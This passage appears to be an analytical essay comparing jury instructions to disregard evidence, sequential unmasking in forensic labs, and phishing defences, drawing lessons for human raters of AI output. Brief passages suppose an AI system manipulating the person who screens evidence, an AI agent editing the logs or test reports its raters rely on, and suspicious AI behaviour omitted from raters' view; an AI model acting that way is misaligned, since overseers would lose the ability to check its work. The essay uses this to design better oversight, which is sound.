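Jurors sometimes hear forbidden evidence because a witness blurts it out. A new trial is expensive, so the judge usually tells the jurors to disregard the evidence, and higher courts presume that they do. The Supreme Court has made exceptions, as in *Bruton v. United States* (1968), which held that an instruction isn't enough protection when jurors in a joint trial hear one defendant's confession incriminating another.

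Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and a small effect remained even when judges told jurors to disregard it. These instructions seemed to work better when the judge gave a reason, especially one about the quality of the evidence, such as that it was unreliable. They worked less well when the judge said that the police had obtained the evidence illegally. Evidence also had more influence when a lawyer objected to it and the judge allowed it, so a failed objection can hurt the side that makes it.

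Sklansky thinks lawyers and psychologists have been too quick to dismiss instructions to disregard evidence as useless. Jurors can't forget evidence on command, but the judge only asks them not to use it, and all legal reasoning depends on people's ability to base decisions on some facts and not others. He lists 33 studies of mock jurors, who judge an imaginary trial. The instructions worked in some studies, failed in others, and backfired in a few.

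He also finds faults in the studies that make instructions look less effective than they are. Some studies compared people who heard the evidence and the instruction with people who never heard the evidence, but not with people who heard the evidence without the instruction. Such a comparison can show whether an instruction removes the evidence's effect entirely, but not whether it reduces it. In most studies the participants judged alone, although real jurors deliberate and can remind one another of the rules. Some instructions made little sense. In one study, the judge told mock jurors to use a man's earlier conviction only to help identify the robber, which allowed the inference that the character rule is supposed to prevent.

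*Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024) includes both comparisons. Its 1,432 American participants heard about five minutes of evidence on an employee accused of theft, with six points for each side. In some versions, a witness also revealed something about the man's past. In others, participants learned of an illegally recorded phone call in which he admitted taking the money. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's odds ratios for cases where theft was the only charge.

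| What participants heard | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|
| No forbidden evidence | 56% |
| Past convictions or suspicions (five versions) | 47–61% |
| Recorded admission | 94% |
| Admission, with an instruction to disregard it | 82% |
| Admission, with an explanation of the defendant's rights | 83% |
| Admission, with a warning that disregarding it takes effort | 75% |
| Admission, with a bonus for ignoring it successfully | 75% |

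In the last version, participants could earn 50 cents by giving the same verdict as most of the people who had not heard the recording. The plain instruction removed about 12 of the 38 points that the recording had added, and the two best versions removed about 19. Sklansky is right that instructions have some effect, but they are a poor substitute for excluding the evidence.

None of the five versions about the defendant's past significantly raised the number of guilty verdicts. Engel and colleagues had expected a strong effect and kept making the revelations more damaging to find one. With about 80 people per version, each comparison could have missed an effect of ten percentage points, but some of the five results were above 56% and others below. The version of the paper published in 2026 describes the result more cautiously, as a failure to show that such evidence biases jurors.

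So the evidence that courts exclude to protect accuracy had no clear effect, while the evidence they exclude for other reasons had a huge one. Courts exclude illegal recordings to protect privacy, not because a recorded admission is misleading. Participants who convicted after hearing the recording were disobeying the law, but they were also responding to the strongest evidence in the case. An instruction to disregard information is probably hardest to follow when the information is good evidence. If that is also true of raters, telling them to ignore a cue such as a confident tone could work better than these figures suggest, but only if they recognize that the cue is poor evidence.

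Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tried to improve the usual instruction by adding four elements. In their imaginary murder trial, the forbidden evidence was an old conviction. Jurors promised in advance to disregard forbidden evidence and wrote advice to help future jurors do so. The judge explained that old convictions are less relevant than recent ones. The defense lawyer then suggested that the prosecution had mentioned the conviction because its case was weak.

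In the main test, with 624 people, 46.5% voted guilty after the usual instruction and 37.2% after the improved one. The difference was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.049), which looks for an effect in one direction. There was also hardly any bias to correct, since 43.5% voted guilty without hearing about the conviction and 44.7% after hearing about it with no objection. People given the improved instruction voted guilty less often than those who had never heard the evidence. The instruction may have made jurors more lenient in general rather than helping them disregard the evidence, perhaps because it included an argument that the prosecution's case was weak.

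### Convictions are not errors

The verdicts in these experiments are neither right nor wrong, because the cases are imaginary. Engel and colleagues chose their theft case because people could reasonably disagree about it. If an instruction lowers convictions from 94% to 82%, nobody can say whether it has prevented wrongful convictions or caused wrongful acquittals. The experiments can show whether people obey the rule, but not whether the rule makes verdicts more accurate. Real trials can rarely show this either, because the truth usually remains unknown.

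A single piece of evidence is also unusually likely to change the verdict when a case is evenly balanced. In a real trial with days of testimony, one remark may matter less. Most mock jurors also judge alone and quickly; those in Sandberg and colleagues' study spent about eight minutes on the main test. This is a serious weakness in research on juries, but it makes the results more relevant to raters, who usually work alone and under time pressure too.

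Researchers could get a better answer by studying raters. They could plant faults in some programs, attach a fake endorsement to half of all the programs, and tell some raters to disregard it. Because they would know which programs were faulty, they could count false acceptances and false rejections separately. They could also replace the fake endorsement with a truthful test result, to see whether raters find real evidence harder to disregard.

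### Taking out less

A judge can often remove the harmful part of a piece of evidence and keep the rest. In an experiment published in 2017, the psychologist Jessica Salerno found that gruesome color photographs of a murder victim increased convictions by disgusting jurors, but black-and-white versions did not increase convictions. A black-and-white photograph still shows the position and size of a wound. It would be a bad substitute if the case depended on the color of a bruise, so someone who understands the dispute still has to decide what the jury can do without.

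*Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* (2025), an article for trial lawyers, proposes the same approach for recorded interrogations. In one recording, a detective told the suspect, "I know that you were right there." Jurors need to hear the detective's questions to understand the suspect's replies, but the detective's certainty may sound like expert knowledge. The article describes a brief that urged courts to cut such remarks from the recording, arguing that telling jurors to ignore them would not work.

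Some evidence may need no restriction. Sklansky reports little evidence that juries overrate hearsay, and some evidence that they don't. In one study he lists, Kerri Pickel found in 1995 that mock jurors followed an instruction to disregard hearsay whether or not the judge explained the rule. When the evidence was a prior conviction, they complied only if the judge gave no explanation, which fits poorly with Steblay and colleagues' finding that reasons help. If jurors already discount secondhand reports, hiding those reports loses evidence without correcting a bias. The best remaining argument for the hearsay rule would then be that it encourages lawyers to produce the original witness.

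This is a useful test for any proposal to hide something from raters. Before removing an AI's explanations, for instance, a developer should check whether raters give them too much weight. Jain and colleagues tested this by comparing fact-checkers who saw an AI's reasoning and verdicts with others who saw only its quotes. Many rules of evidence date from long before anyone could run such a comparison.

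### The person who sees everything

Courts can hide evidence with less risk than most institutions because the judge who decides what to hide has seen it. The judge examines the disputed item, normally out of the jury's hearing, and applies published rules. Wistrich and colleagues' results suggest that seeing the item will affect the judge, but the damage is limited because the judge decides only whether the jury should see it, and the jury gives the verdict. Some forensic laboratories separate the roles in a similar way, with one person holding the case file while the analyst works without it.

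In Christiano's scheme for splitting questions, no one sees the whole question, because anyone who did would be exposed to attack. Courts accept that risk by letting the judge see evidence kept from the jury, so that somebody can notice when the jury is missing something essential. This seems reasonable for ordinary persuasion, but less so if an AI system could reliably manipulate the person doing the screening, who might then hide what the raters most need to see.

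The two sides also check the judge's decisions. Either lawyer may object to the other's evidence, and if the judge excludes a lawyer's evidence, that lawyer may put on record what it would have shown so that an appeals court can review the decision. But appeals courts seldom intervene. According to a count that Wistrich and colleagues cite, appeals courts overturned only 30 federal trial verdicts in 1990 because of mistakes about evidence, when federal courts were holding about 20,000 trials a year. The judge had wrongly admitted evidence in 16 of those cases and wrongly excluded it in the other 14. The threat of an appeal may still make judges more careful, and lawyers' objections affect many more decisions before the verdict.

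In most of the AI experiments, nobody could object to what the raters didn't see. When GPT-5-mini divided a conversation about gardening into subquestions and left out the AI's suspicious behavior, no opponent could ask for the missing question. A second AI system with access to the whole conversation could raise such objections. It would need an incentive to find omissions, as an opposing lawyer has, and someone other than the system that wrote the subquestions would have to rule on its objections.

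Under Rule 106, the rule of completeness, if a lawyer introduces part of a statement, the other side can require the lawyer to also introduce, at the same time, any other part that the jury should in fairness consider. Suppose a suspect told the police, "I was in the shop that night, but I left before the shooting." A prosecutor who plays only the first half misleads the jury, even though the suspect did say those words. The defense can have the second half played immediately instead of waiting for its own turn, when jurors may already have settled on a story. A 2023 amendment extended the rule to unrecorded spoken statements and let the other side complete a statement even if the hearsay rule would otherwise exclude the missing part.

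Verified quotes in AI debates can mislead in the same way, so a rule of completeness would be a natural addition. It works only if the opponent has read the whole source, notices what is missing, and has enough room to answer. Rule 106 sets no length limit, but Ought allowed only 200 characters for a rebuttal. If the opponent could have added as many passages as fairness required, Ought's judges might not have accepted the false claim about high-school activists.

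## Forensic examiners who see the case file last

Linear sequential unmasking, a method that some forensic laboratories use, mostly delays information, whereas rules of evidence keep some information from jurors permanently. The examiner analyzes the trace from the crime scene, such as a fingerprint or a stain, and records a conclusion before seeing the suspect's fingerprint or DNA profile. Any case information that the comparison requires comes after that. The examiner may revise the first analysis but has to log every change. By the end, the examiner has seen everything relevant to the comparison.

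Laboratories do this to prevent contextual bias, in which irrelevant information influences a comparison. In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an innocent man, and several other experts confirmed the match. Examiners often know more about a case than they need to. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, reports that fingerprint examiners learn about the suspect's criminal history more than 40% of the time. Police may also make it obvious what answer they expect. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, give the example of a request form that reads "Please match these bullets to this gun". That wording is a cue even if whoever wrote it didn't mean to manipulate anyone.

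### One DNA comparison, step by step

In *Sequential Unmasking*, Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed dividing DNA testing between two people. A case manager who knows the whole case decides what to test and how, and an analyst who knows none of the background interprets the results.

At each DNA location that a laboratory tests, a person has two genetic variants, called alleles, one from each parent. The laboratory numbers the alleles, and its equipment displays them as peaks on a chart. Suppose an analyst tests a stain from a sexual assault and sees clear peaks for alleles 12, 14 and 16 at one location, plus a tiny bump at 17.

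| Step | What the analyst sees | What the analyst records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chart for the stain | Alleles 12, 14 and 16, with the bump at 17 dismissed as noise; two contributors; probably no missing alleles |
| 2 | The victim's profile: 12, 14 | The other contributor has a 16, paired with a 12, a 14 or a second 16 |
| 3 | Nothing new | How common people with those combinations are in the population |
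| 4 | The suspect's profile: 16, 17 | The suspect is excluded |

An analyst who had seen the suspect's profile first might have taken the bump for a real 17. The other contributor would then have to have a 16 and a 17, as the suspect does, and the exclusion would become a match. An analyst could honestly read the bump either way. Krane and colleagues worried most about ambiguous results like this, which are common when a sample is small, degraded or a mixture of several people's DNA.

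The 2008 proposal left open what should happen if the analyst looks again after step 4 and decides the bump was real after all. *Context Management Toolbox* (2015), a letter by Itiel Dror, William Thompson and others, introduced linear sequential unmasking to address this. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains, the method limits the changes an examiner may make after seeing the suspect's sample and requires a record of them. Forbidding all changes would discard evidence, because a suspect's clear fingerprint can help an examiner notice a real feature of a smudged one. But if examiners could change anything freely, the first analysis would not constrain their conclusions.

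An expanded version covers other kinds of expert work and information. It ranks each item by how biasing, objective and relevant it is, and the examiner starts with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert who studies the questioned document before seeing any of the suspect's handwriting. The criteria can conflict. The suspect's handwriting is essential to the comparison but also very likely to bias it, so the expert does see it, but only after studying the questioned document.

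### Experts who contradicted themselves

The best-known experiment on contextual bias tested only five fingerprint experts, who had an average of 17 years' experience (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006, *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*). They had agreed to be tested at some unannounced time in the following year. A colleague brought each expert a pair of prints and said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. Each pair actually came from an old case in which the same expert had declared a match. The experts had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background information.

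Three of the five examiners now said the prints didn't match, a fourth said there wasn't enough information to decide, and only one repeated the original verdict. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing about the study or the story, judged all five pairs to be matches.

*Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, a 2020 review by Curley, Munro and colleagues, points out that the study behind these results had no control group. Some experts might have changed their minds about a difficult print after five years even without a misleading story. The story was also unusually strong and pushed the experts towards false rejections. Courts have more reason to fear a false acceptance, in which an examiner links an innocent person to a crime.

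A second study from 2006, by Dror and Charlton, looked at whether six experts changed their earlier decisions in either direction. The experts abandoned 5 of 24 earlier matches but only 1 of 24 earlier exclusions. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at Canada's border agency, concluded that context had done little to create matches. Krane and colleagues replied that police mostly submit evidence they expect to be incriminating, so bias in real cases will usually favor a match. They added that false exclusions matter too, since they can let guilty people go free.

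An older experiment, which Krane and colleagues describe in the same exchange, comes closer to testing whether hiding context makes examiners more accurate. In 1984 L. S. Miller gave three forged checks to 12 people trained in document examination, four of whom were already qualified to testify. Six received potentially biasing information about the case and handwriting from one suspect, who was innocent. Of these six, four wrongly concluded that the suspect had signed the checks, one was undecided, and one was right. The other six received no such information and correctly eliminated all of their suspects. But they had handwriting from three suspects instead of one, which may also have made them less likely to expect a match, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the missing case information.

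Many more experiments have followed. According to *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko found 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines in which confirmation bias influenced judgments. Curley and colleagues repeat the review's criticisms of small samples, faulty statistics and missing details about how researchers assigned people to groups. They also describe studies that found no effect, including one on shoe prints, and a study in which misleading context influenced novices more than experts.

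Bias can also change the kind of errors people make without changing how many. In an experiment by Searston, Tangen and Eva that Curley and colleagues describe, participants declared more matches when the crime was serious, but their overall accuracy stayed the same. They had lowered their standard for a match, which produces more false matches and fewer missed ones. A court that considers convicting an innocent person much worse than acquitting a guilty one should still care about this shift.

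### Which information does an examiner need?

Everyone agrees that examiners should see task-relevant information, meaning whatever they need to reach a conclusion by their own methods, but they disagree about what qualifies. Krane and colleagues would keep analysts from learning about a suspect's history or motives, eyewitness identifications, or confessions. They accept that analysts may need other facts, such as what material a sample came from, which can determine how to extract the DNA.

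Norah Rudin and Keith Inman, two forensic scientists who signed the 2008 letter, have argued that ignorance of the context may do more harm than bias. As Curley and colleagues summarize their view, an examiner who doesn't know what question a case raises may run tests that are worthless or even lead to injustice. Suppose police find a bloody knife in a suspect's own kitchen. The suspect's DNA on the handle proves very little, but identifying the blood on the blade may be crucial. An analyst who doesn't know where the knife came from could waste time, or a tiny sample, testing the handle.

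The case manager can address this objection by using the context to choose the tests and then releasing information to the analyst in stages. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a similar division of work in the Dutch police. Only the examiner who assesses the quality of a fingerprint and decides how thoroughly to search for it knows the context. If an attacker fled through a hallway, a bloody print on the hallway wall gets more effort than a print on the inside of the apartment door. Once the print is in the search system, the screen shows little more than a case number and the unit that entered it.

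A case manager, like a trial judge who screens evidence, has to see information that others aren't allowed to see. Krane and colleagues worried that managers might accidentally leak this information to analysts, and suggested a formal firewall between them. But a firewall wouldn't stop a manager who is convinced of the suspect's guilt from sending only the samples most likely to confirm it. The analyst could then interpret every sample without bias and still contribute to a one-sided case.

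Other critics go further and argue that supposedly irrelevant context makes examiners more accurate. They have a point, because most people who confess are probably guilty. If 1,000 suspects have confessed, 900 of them might have left the fingerprint at the scene. Suppose an examiner who sees only the prints declares a match for 80% of those 900 and 5% of the other 100. An examiner who also knows about the confessions lowers the standard and declares a match for 90% of the first group and 15% of the second.

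| What the examiner knows | Correct matches | False matches | Correct verdicts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints only | 720 | 5 | 815 |
| Prints and confession | 810 | 15 | 895 |

An examiner who knows about the confession reaches 80 more correct verdicts but makes three times as many false matches. The extra false matches involve people who confessed although the print wasn't theirs, and these people most need an independent check. Jurors will hear about the confession separately, so if they treat the match as independent support for it, they count the confession twice.

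The examiner can become more accurate while the court becomes less accurate, which Thompson calls the criminalist's paradox. He explored the problem in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (2023), using a statistical model fitted to data on fingerprint examiners. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* summarizes his results as showing that a lower standard for declaring a match can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. Curley and colleagues cite the case of Josiah Sutton, who was wrongly convicted of rape. The victim's identification of Sutton influenced the DNA analysis, and the DNA result may have influenced the victim's testimony. The jury apparently treated the two as separate pieces of evidence.

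The paradox would also arise if a company combined several checks on an AI system's output. A rater who knows that a program passed its automated tests may judge it more accurately, but the rater's verdict is then no longer a separate check on the tests.

### What working laboratories have found

Krane and colleagues wrote that sequential unmasking costs virtually nothing and that some laboratories already used it. According to Dror, the FBI adopted a linear procedure after the Mayfield error. But adoption has been slow. Costa Rica's national forensic laboratory tried the method on questioned documents and published the results in December 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Costa Rica* (2025), which describes that pilot, notes that very few laboratories anywhere have successfully introduced significant measures against bias.

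In *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (2022), Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues offered a way to apply the expanded version in casework. When CSAFE, a research center for forensic statistics, announced the tool's worksheet, the developers were still looking for laboratories to test how well it worked. The method is harder to apply at the crime scene, because somebody has to tell investigators where to go and usually why. *Decision-making at the crime scene* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear how the method could work there.

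There is little evidence on cost. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes a program in Houston that disguises test samples as ordinary cases. The program required a significant initial outlay on supplies, but outside toxicology, preparing the samples each year cost little compared with conventional proficiency tests. Sequential unmasking needs hardly any supplies, and its main expense is probably the time of a second qualified person, which would be a burden for a small laboratory. *A risk-based approach to cognitive bias in forensic science* reports that Forensic Science SA, an Australian laboratory, assessed the risk of bias across its disciplines and saw limited benefit in adding to its existing measures.

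The clearest field evidence concerns second opinions on bullets and cartridge cases. In a European study of real casework, a second examiner checked each comparison, either knowing or not knowing the first examiner's conclusion. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, a summary by the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, reports 42.3% disagreement about the strength of the evidence when the second examiner was blind and 12.5% when the second examiner knew the first conclusion. Scurich and Albright add that the difference was larger when the first examiner had the higher professional status, so deference probably explains part of it. In Houston, the two examiners initially reached different conclusions in 8 of 40 blind checks on firearms evidence. They settled all eight by discussion, which gives the more senior examiner another chance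 to prevail.

More disagreement doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy. Nobody knew the right answers in the European study, so the blind examiners may have caught mistakes, made new ones, or only revealed how much examiners normally differ. Scurich and Albright describe a 2023 proficiency test with known answers, in which examiners wrongly matched 19.2% of the difficult bullets. Some had assumed that at least one bullet must match. A colleague who knew one examiner's wrong conclusion checked it and agreed, but one case isn't enough to tell how often a blind check would catch such errors.

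Gains in accuracy from hiding context have therefore appeared only in experiments, and even there the evidence is mixed. Soon after the 2008 proposal, the biologist Jeffrey Wells wrote that if laboratories adopted it, "we wouldn't know whether or not any good had been done". A laboratory could find out by using disguised test cases like Houston's. It could give examiners the case information first in half of them and last in the other half, then compare the number of false matches and false exclusions. The log of changes would also show whether examiners who revised their first analysis had corrected a mistake or abandoned a correct conclusion.

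## Hidden web addresses, warnings and delays against phishing

Phishing is fraud in which a message that seems to come from a bank, an employer or a popular website leads the reader to a copy of the real login page, which collects their password. Researchers know which test messages are fake, so they can count how often people trust a fake message and how often they reject a real one. Companies can also test a protection on ordinary users while real attackers try to get around it.

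A false acceptance here means trusting a fake message or page, and a false rejection means distrusting a genuine one. A good copy of a page looks exactly like the original, so the web address, or URL, is often the only evidence of who runs the page. But attackers can write most of that address.

### Reading an address from right to left

The invented address `yourbank.com.login.example.net/yourbank` belongs to whoever registered example.net, not to a bank. To work that out, a reader has to ignore the slash and everything after it, then read the rest from the right. The last part, example.net, is the registrable domain, which identifies the owner. (Some registrable domains have three parts, such as bbc.co.uk.) According to *Guidelines for URL Display* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, a site fully controls the text before its registrable domain and after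 the slash, and can use both to mislead. The text in those places is therefore mostly a cue to who owns the site, rather than evidence of it.

In *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020) showed 94 American online workers a series of web addresses, without any surrounding page or email, and asked whose site each one led to. Participants could also answer that an address looked fake.

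| Disguise | Correct answers | Would showing only the domain remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| None (genuine address) | 93.0% | – |
| Misspelled domain | 69.8% | No |
| Lookalike letters from another alphabet | 52.7% | No |
| Familiar name after the slash | 39.8% | Yes |
| Number instead of a name | 35.0% | No |
| Familiar name in front of the domain | 31.1% | Yes |
| Very long string in front of the domain | 25.8% | Yes |

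Across all the disguises, people answered correctly 40% of the time, though 97% had said they knew how to read a URL. Only 16% mainly looked for the domain, while 73% looked for the name of an organization, which an attacker can put almost anywhere.

The text around the domain can also lead people to reject genuine sites. In another exercise, participants marked the parts of each address that helped them identify the site. One address was the real login page of Chase, an American bank, and began with "secure05b". Six people marked only that part and found it suspicious.

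### Google's year of hiding addresses

Chrome's developers hoped to prevent such mistakes by hiding the misleading parts of web addresses. According to 9to5Google (2020), they cited a study in which a brand name after the slash fooled more than 60% of people. Reynolds and colleagues' experiment found the same rate.

Under the rules Chromium published for the trial, Chrome hid everything after the domain but usually kept any subdomain in front of it. If the subdomain and domain together were longer than 25 characters, Chrome showed only the domain. The developers chose that limit so that more than 95% of page loads would stay below it. The trial's code also removed the subdomain if it contained a well-known brand name that wasn't the site's own. Users could see the full address by pointing at the address bar or clicking on it.

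The experiment ran from June 2020 to June 2021, according to The Record's *Google abandons experiment to show simplified domain URLs in Chrome* (2021). Google planned to test the display in laboratory and survey studies and on a small share of real users. The developers later deleted it because it "didn't move relevant security metrics", according to Chromium's *Delete simplified domain experiment*. The note contains no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the display had no benefit or one too small to matter. They also can't tell whether people distrusted fewer genuine sites.

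Removing a cue helps only people who were acting on it, and many people never look at the address. This limits the net gain expected under the break-even rule from hiding cues while keeping the evidence. Lin, Greenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Does Domain Highlighting Help People Identify Phishing Sites?*, had 22 people think aloud while judging web pages. Nine relied only on the page itself, including its logos, layout and links to a privacy policy, all of which a phisher can copy. One person noticed "paypa1" in the address, with a number in place of the last letter, but trusted the page because it looked familiar. Chrome's trial left all of that kind of page content in view.

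Hiding the address also removed information that people used for other purposes. One user quoted by The Record had relied on it to know where they were on a site and now felt as if they were always on the home page. gHacks' *Google ends Simplified URL experiment in Chrome* (2021) points out that the full address is valuable on sites such as WordPress and Blogger, where many people publish under one domain and the text around it may be the only sign of who wrote the page. The Daily Swig's *Grand omnibox experiment failed to hit the mark* reports that other critics warned the display could hide addresses by accident or help sites mask their domains. According to Chrome Unboxed, some users suspected that playing down individual addresses served Google's interests more than theirs.

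This kind of loss is hard to avoid when attackers can read the rules too, as one of the trial's rules shows. Browsers use a public list to tell where one owner's domain ends and another's begins, and hosting companies can add themselves to it so that browsers treat each customer's site as separate. Chrome ignored those entries when it shortened addresses, because otherwise the owners of malicious sites would have had a reason to join the list. As a result, a blog with a long name on a shared host could have appeared under the host's name alone.

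Attackers can also make the domain itself misleading. Since 2023 the public has been able to register domains ending in .zip, which *Unpacking .zip* (2026) describes as a source of confusion between websites and files. Someone who sees "report.zip" may think it is a file, and showing only the domain doesn't correct that mistake.

### Highlighting the part that matters

Several browsers show the full address but put the domain in black and the rest in grey. Lin and colleagues showed participants web pages with addresses in this format. At first, participants rated 57% of the fake pages as safe. When the researchers told them to look at the address bar, without saying what to look for, that fell to 44%, and their ratings of genuine pages barely changed. But nobody saw the pages without highlighting, so the improvement may have come entirely from the instruction.

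Xiong, Proctor and colleagues (2017), in *Is Domain Highlighting Actually Helpful in Identifying Phishing Web Pages?*, separated the effects of the instruction and the highlighting in an online experiment with 320 people. The instruction cut the share of fake pages that people rated as safe from 49.1% to 31.6%, while the share of genuine pages rated as safe fell only from 82.8% to 80.3%. The instruction always came in the second round, so practice may explain part of its effect. Highlighting made much less difference. After the instruction, people rated 30.4% of the fake pages as safe with highlighting and 32.7% without it. In a smaller eye-tracking experiment, the highlighted domains attracted people's gaze, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that people didn't know what to do with what they saw.

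Showing only the domain may work slightly better than highlighting it within the full address. The table compares three studies under conditions that directed people's attention to the address.

| Study | What people saw | Fakes caught | Genuine ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, online | Plain address | 37.0% | 82.1% |
| | Domain highlighted | 46.2% | 78.5% |
| Volkamer, Gerber and Renaud (2016) | Domain highlighted | 49.5% | 67.5% |
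| | Domain only | 59.6% | 68.6% |
| Mossano and colleagues | Plain address | 71.4% | 88.1% |
| | Domain highlighted | 73.5% | 91.4% |
| | Domain only | 76.4% | 93.1% |

(Xiong and colleagues let people answer "unsure", which is why highlighting could raise the share of fakes caught by nine points while hardly changing the share rated as safe.)

*Influence of URL Formatting on Users' Phishing URL Detection* (Mossano, Kulyk and colleagues, 2023) had 200 German participants judge six fake and six genuine emails, with each link's address shown when they pointed at it. None of the differences in its rows of the table is statistically significant. But the study had enough participants to detect only a medium-sized effect, so a real gain of five points is still possible. If the gain is real, hiding the text reduced both kinds of error, which is rare for a restriction. Mossano and colleagues expect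 any effect to be smaller in daily life, where people open email to get something done, not to check links.

Their results also help explain why Google's trial failed. People caught at least 76% of the fakes that used an unrelated domain, a number or a misplaced brand name, however the researchers displayed the address. They caught only 42% to 59% of those with a misspelled domain, such as "netfllx". People in Reynolds and colleagues' test did best on misspellings, but they could get the right answer by copying the domain without noticing the mistake. Mossano and colleagues' task is closer to real phishing, and its most successful disguise, the misspelled domain, remains when the rest of the address is hidden.

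### Showing the address at the moment of the click

A warning or a well-placed address adds information when the person needs it, rather than taking something away. In a 2019 experiment that Mossano and colleagues describe, Justin Petelka, Yixin Zou and Florian Schaub compared a banner in the email, a warning attached to the link, and a full-page browser warning after the click. All three reduced the number of people who reached the fake page. The browser warning reduced it most, but it can appear only if the browser has already flagged the page as suspicious. The warning on the link led to the fewest clicks, especially in a version that disabled the original link and made people click on the address inside the warning.

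A warning on the link also depends on software recognizing a suspicious address. TORPEDO, an email add-on by Melanie Volkamer and colleagues, relies more on the user. When someone points at a link, it shows the address beside the link with the domain in bold and blocks the click for three seconds. It can also display advice about common disguises. In the developers' test, people with TORPEDO caught 85% of phishing emails, compared with 43% for people who saw the address only in the status bar at the bottom of the window. This gain is far larger than any from highlighting or hiding. But TORPEDO combines several changes, so the test can't show how much the delay contributed.

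This approach needs a display the attacker can't write to. Mossano and colleagues mention that attackers can program fake pop-ups showing any address, and Chromium's guidelines warn that a web page can imitate almost anything that appears inside the page area. Raters would face the same problem if an AI agent could edit the log or test report they use to check its work.

The evidence that taking more time helps people spot fake addresses is weaker than the advice to slow down implies. Mossano and colleagues had participants look at each address for at least one second. Those who looked longer caught more fakes, up to roughly four to six seconds. They were not significantly better or worse at recognizing genuine addresses, so they weren't just being more suspicious. Mossano and colleagues treat this as evidence that taking time helps, but participants chose how long to look, and careful people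 may both look longer and know more. Reynolds and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and the time people spent on an address. Randomly assigning people to delays of one, three and ten seconds would be a better test.

These studies don't suggest that haste protects anyone. Phishing messages often demand immediate action, presumably because attackers expect hurried people to make more mistakes. But a delay of a few seconds can be enough only because one short piece of text, the domain, shows who owns the page. A rater checking a long proof has no equivalent, so four seconds is no guide to how long that rater needs.

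### Training employees and counting their reports

Many employers send their staff imitation phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun studied this practice for 15 months with more than 14,000 employees of one company (*Phishing in Organizations*, 2022). Warnings on suspicious emails worked well, but the lessons did not make employees more resistant and may have made them more likely to fall for later phishing emails.

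Grant Ho and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 after an eight-month trial with about 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Employees who received lessons after failing a test had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than that of untrained employees. Most spent a minute or less on the lesson. Employees who had recently completed the mandatory annual security course did not do significantly better.

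These results are weak evidence against training raters. Employees deal with suspicious emails in passing, among many harmless ones, and see the lesson as an interruption to their work, whereas raters are paid to examine each output and can practise on examples with known answers. In that respect, raters are more like the participants in Mossano and colleagues' experiment, who knew they were looking for fakes and made an explicit decision about every email.

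Lain and colleagues had more success with a button for reporting suspicious messages. Employees kept using it throughout the trial, and their reports revealed new phishing campaigns quickly without overwhelming the company. Reporting can work even if most people notice nothing. Suppose each recipient has a 5% chance of reporting a fake, independently of the others. If 100 people receive it, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will report it, and after a report the security team can delete the message from everyone's inbox. With three recipients, the chance is only 14%. AI developers seldom show the same output to 100 raters, so each rater would have to be much better at spotting problems to give the same protection.

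### Removing messages before anyone sees them

Email filters are the most complete restriction, because a blocked message can't persuade anyone. Mossano and colleagues note that filters usually stop basic phishing emails but need time to adapt to new attacks. Attackers can also copy a genuine email word for word and replace only the link, so filters and readers have little besides the link's address to tell the copy from the original.

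AI makes convincing messages easier to write. In a 2024 experiment by Fredrik Heiding and colleagues with 101 people, 54% of recipients clicked on links in personalized emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself. The click rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing emails. The models are now two years old, and newer ones can probably personalize messages at least as well. Advice to look for bad spelling or a clumsy greeting is therefore less useful than it was. But a fake login page still needs a web address, and an attacker can't get the bank's domain by writing well.

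Filters also block genuine messages, and these errors are hard to notice because the recipient doesn't know a message is missing. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming messages are phishing, and a filter blocks 95 of those and 1% of the genuine ones. It then blocks 99 genuine messages, which is more than half of everything it removes. The recipients get five phishing messages among about 9,800, or roughly one in 2,000, and may stop expecting any.

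Google faces the same tradeoff with browser warnings. Chrome Story's *Chromium Tests Flag to Warn Users on Suspicious Sites* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Google engineers added a test setting to Chromium, off by default, that would warn users about sites the Safe Browsing service has flagged as suspicious but not confirmed as malicious. Warning earlier should catch more new phishing pages, many of which would otherwise do their damage before being confirmed, but it will probably also turn people away from more genuine sites.

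A warning at least lets the user see what the software has flagged. Email services do something similar when they move suspected phishing to a separate folder instead of deleting it. Someone waiting for an invoice can recover it from that folder if the filter flagged it by mistake, but they may also find a convincing fake there.
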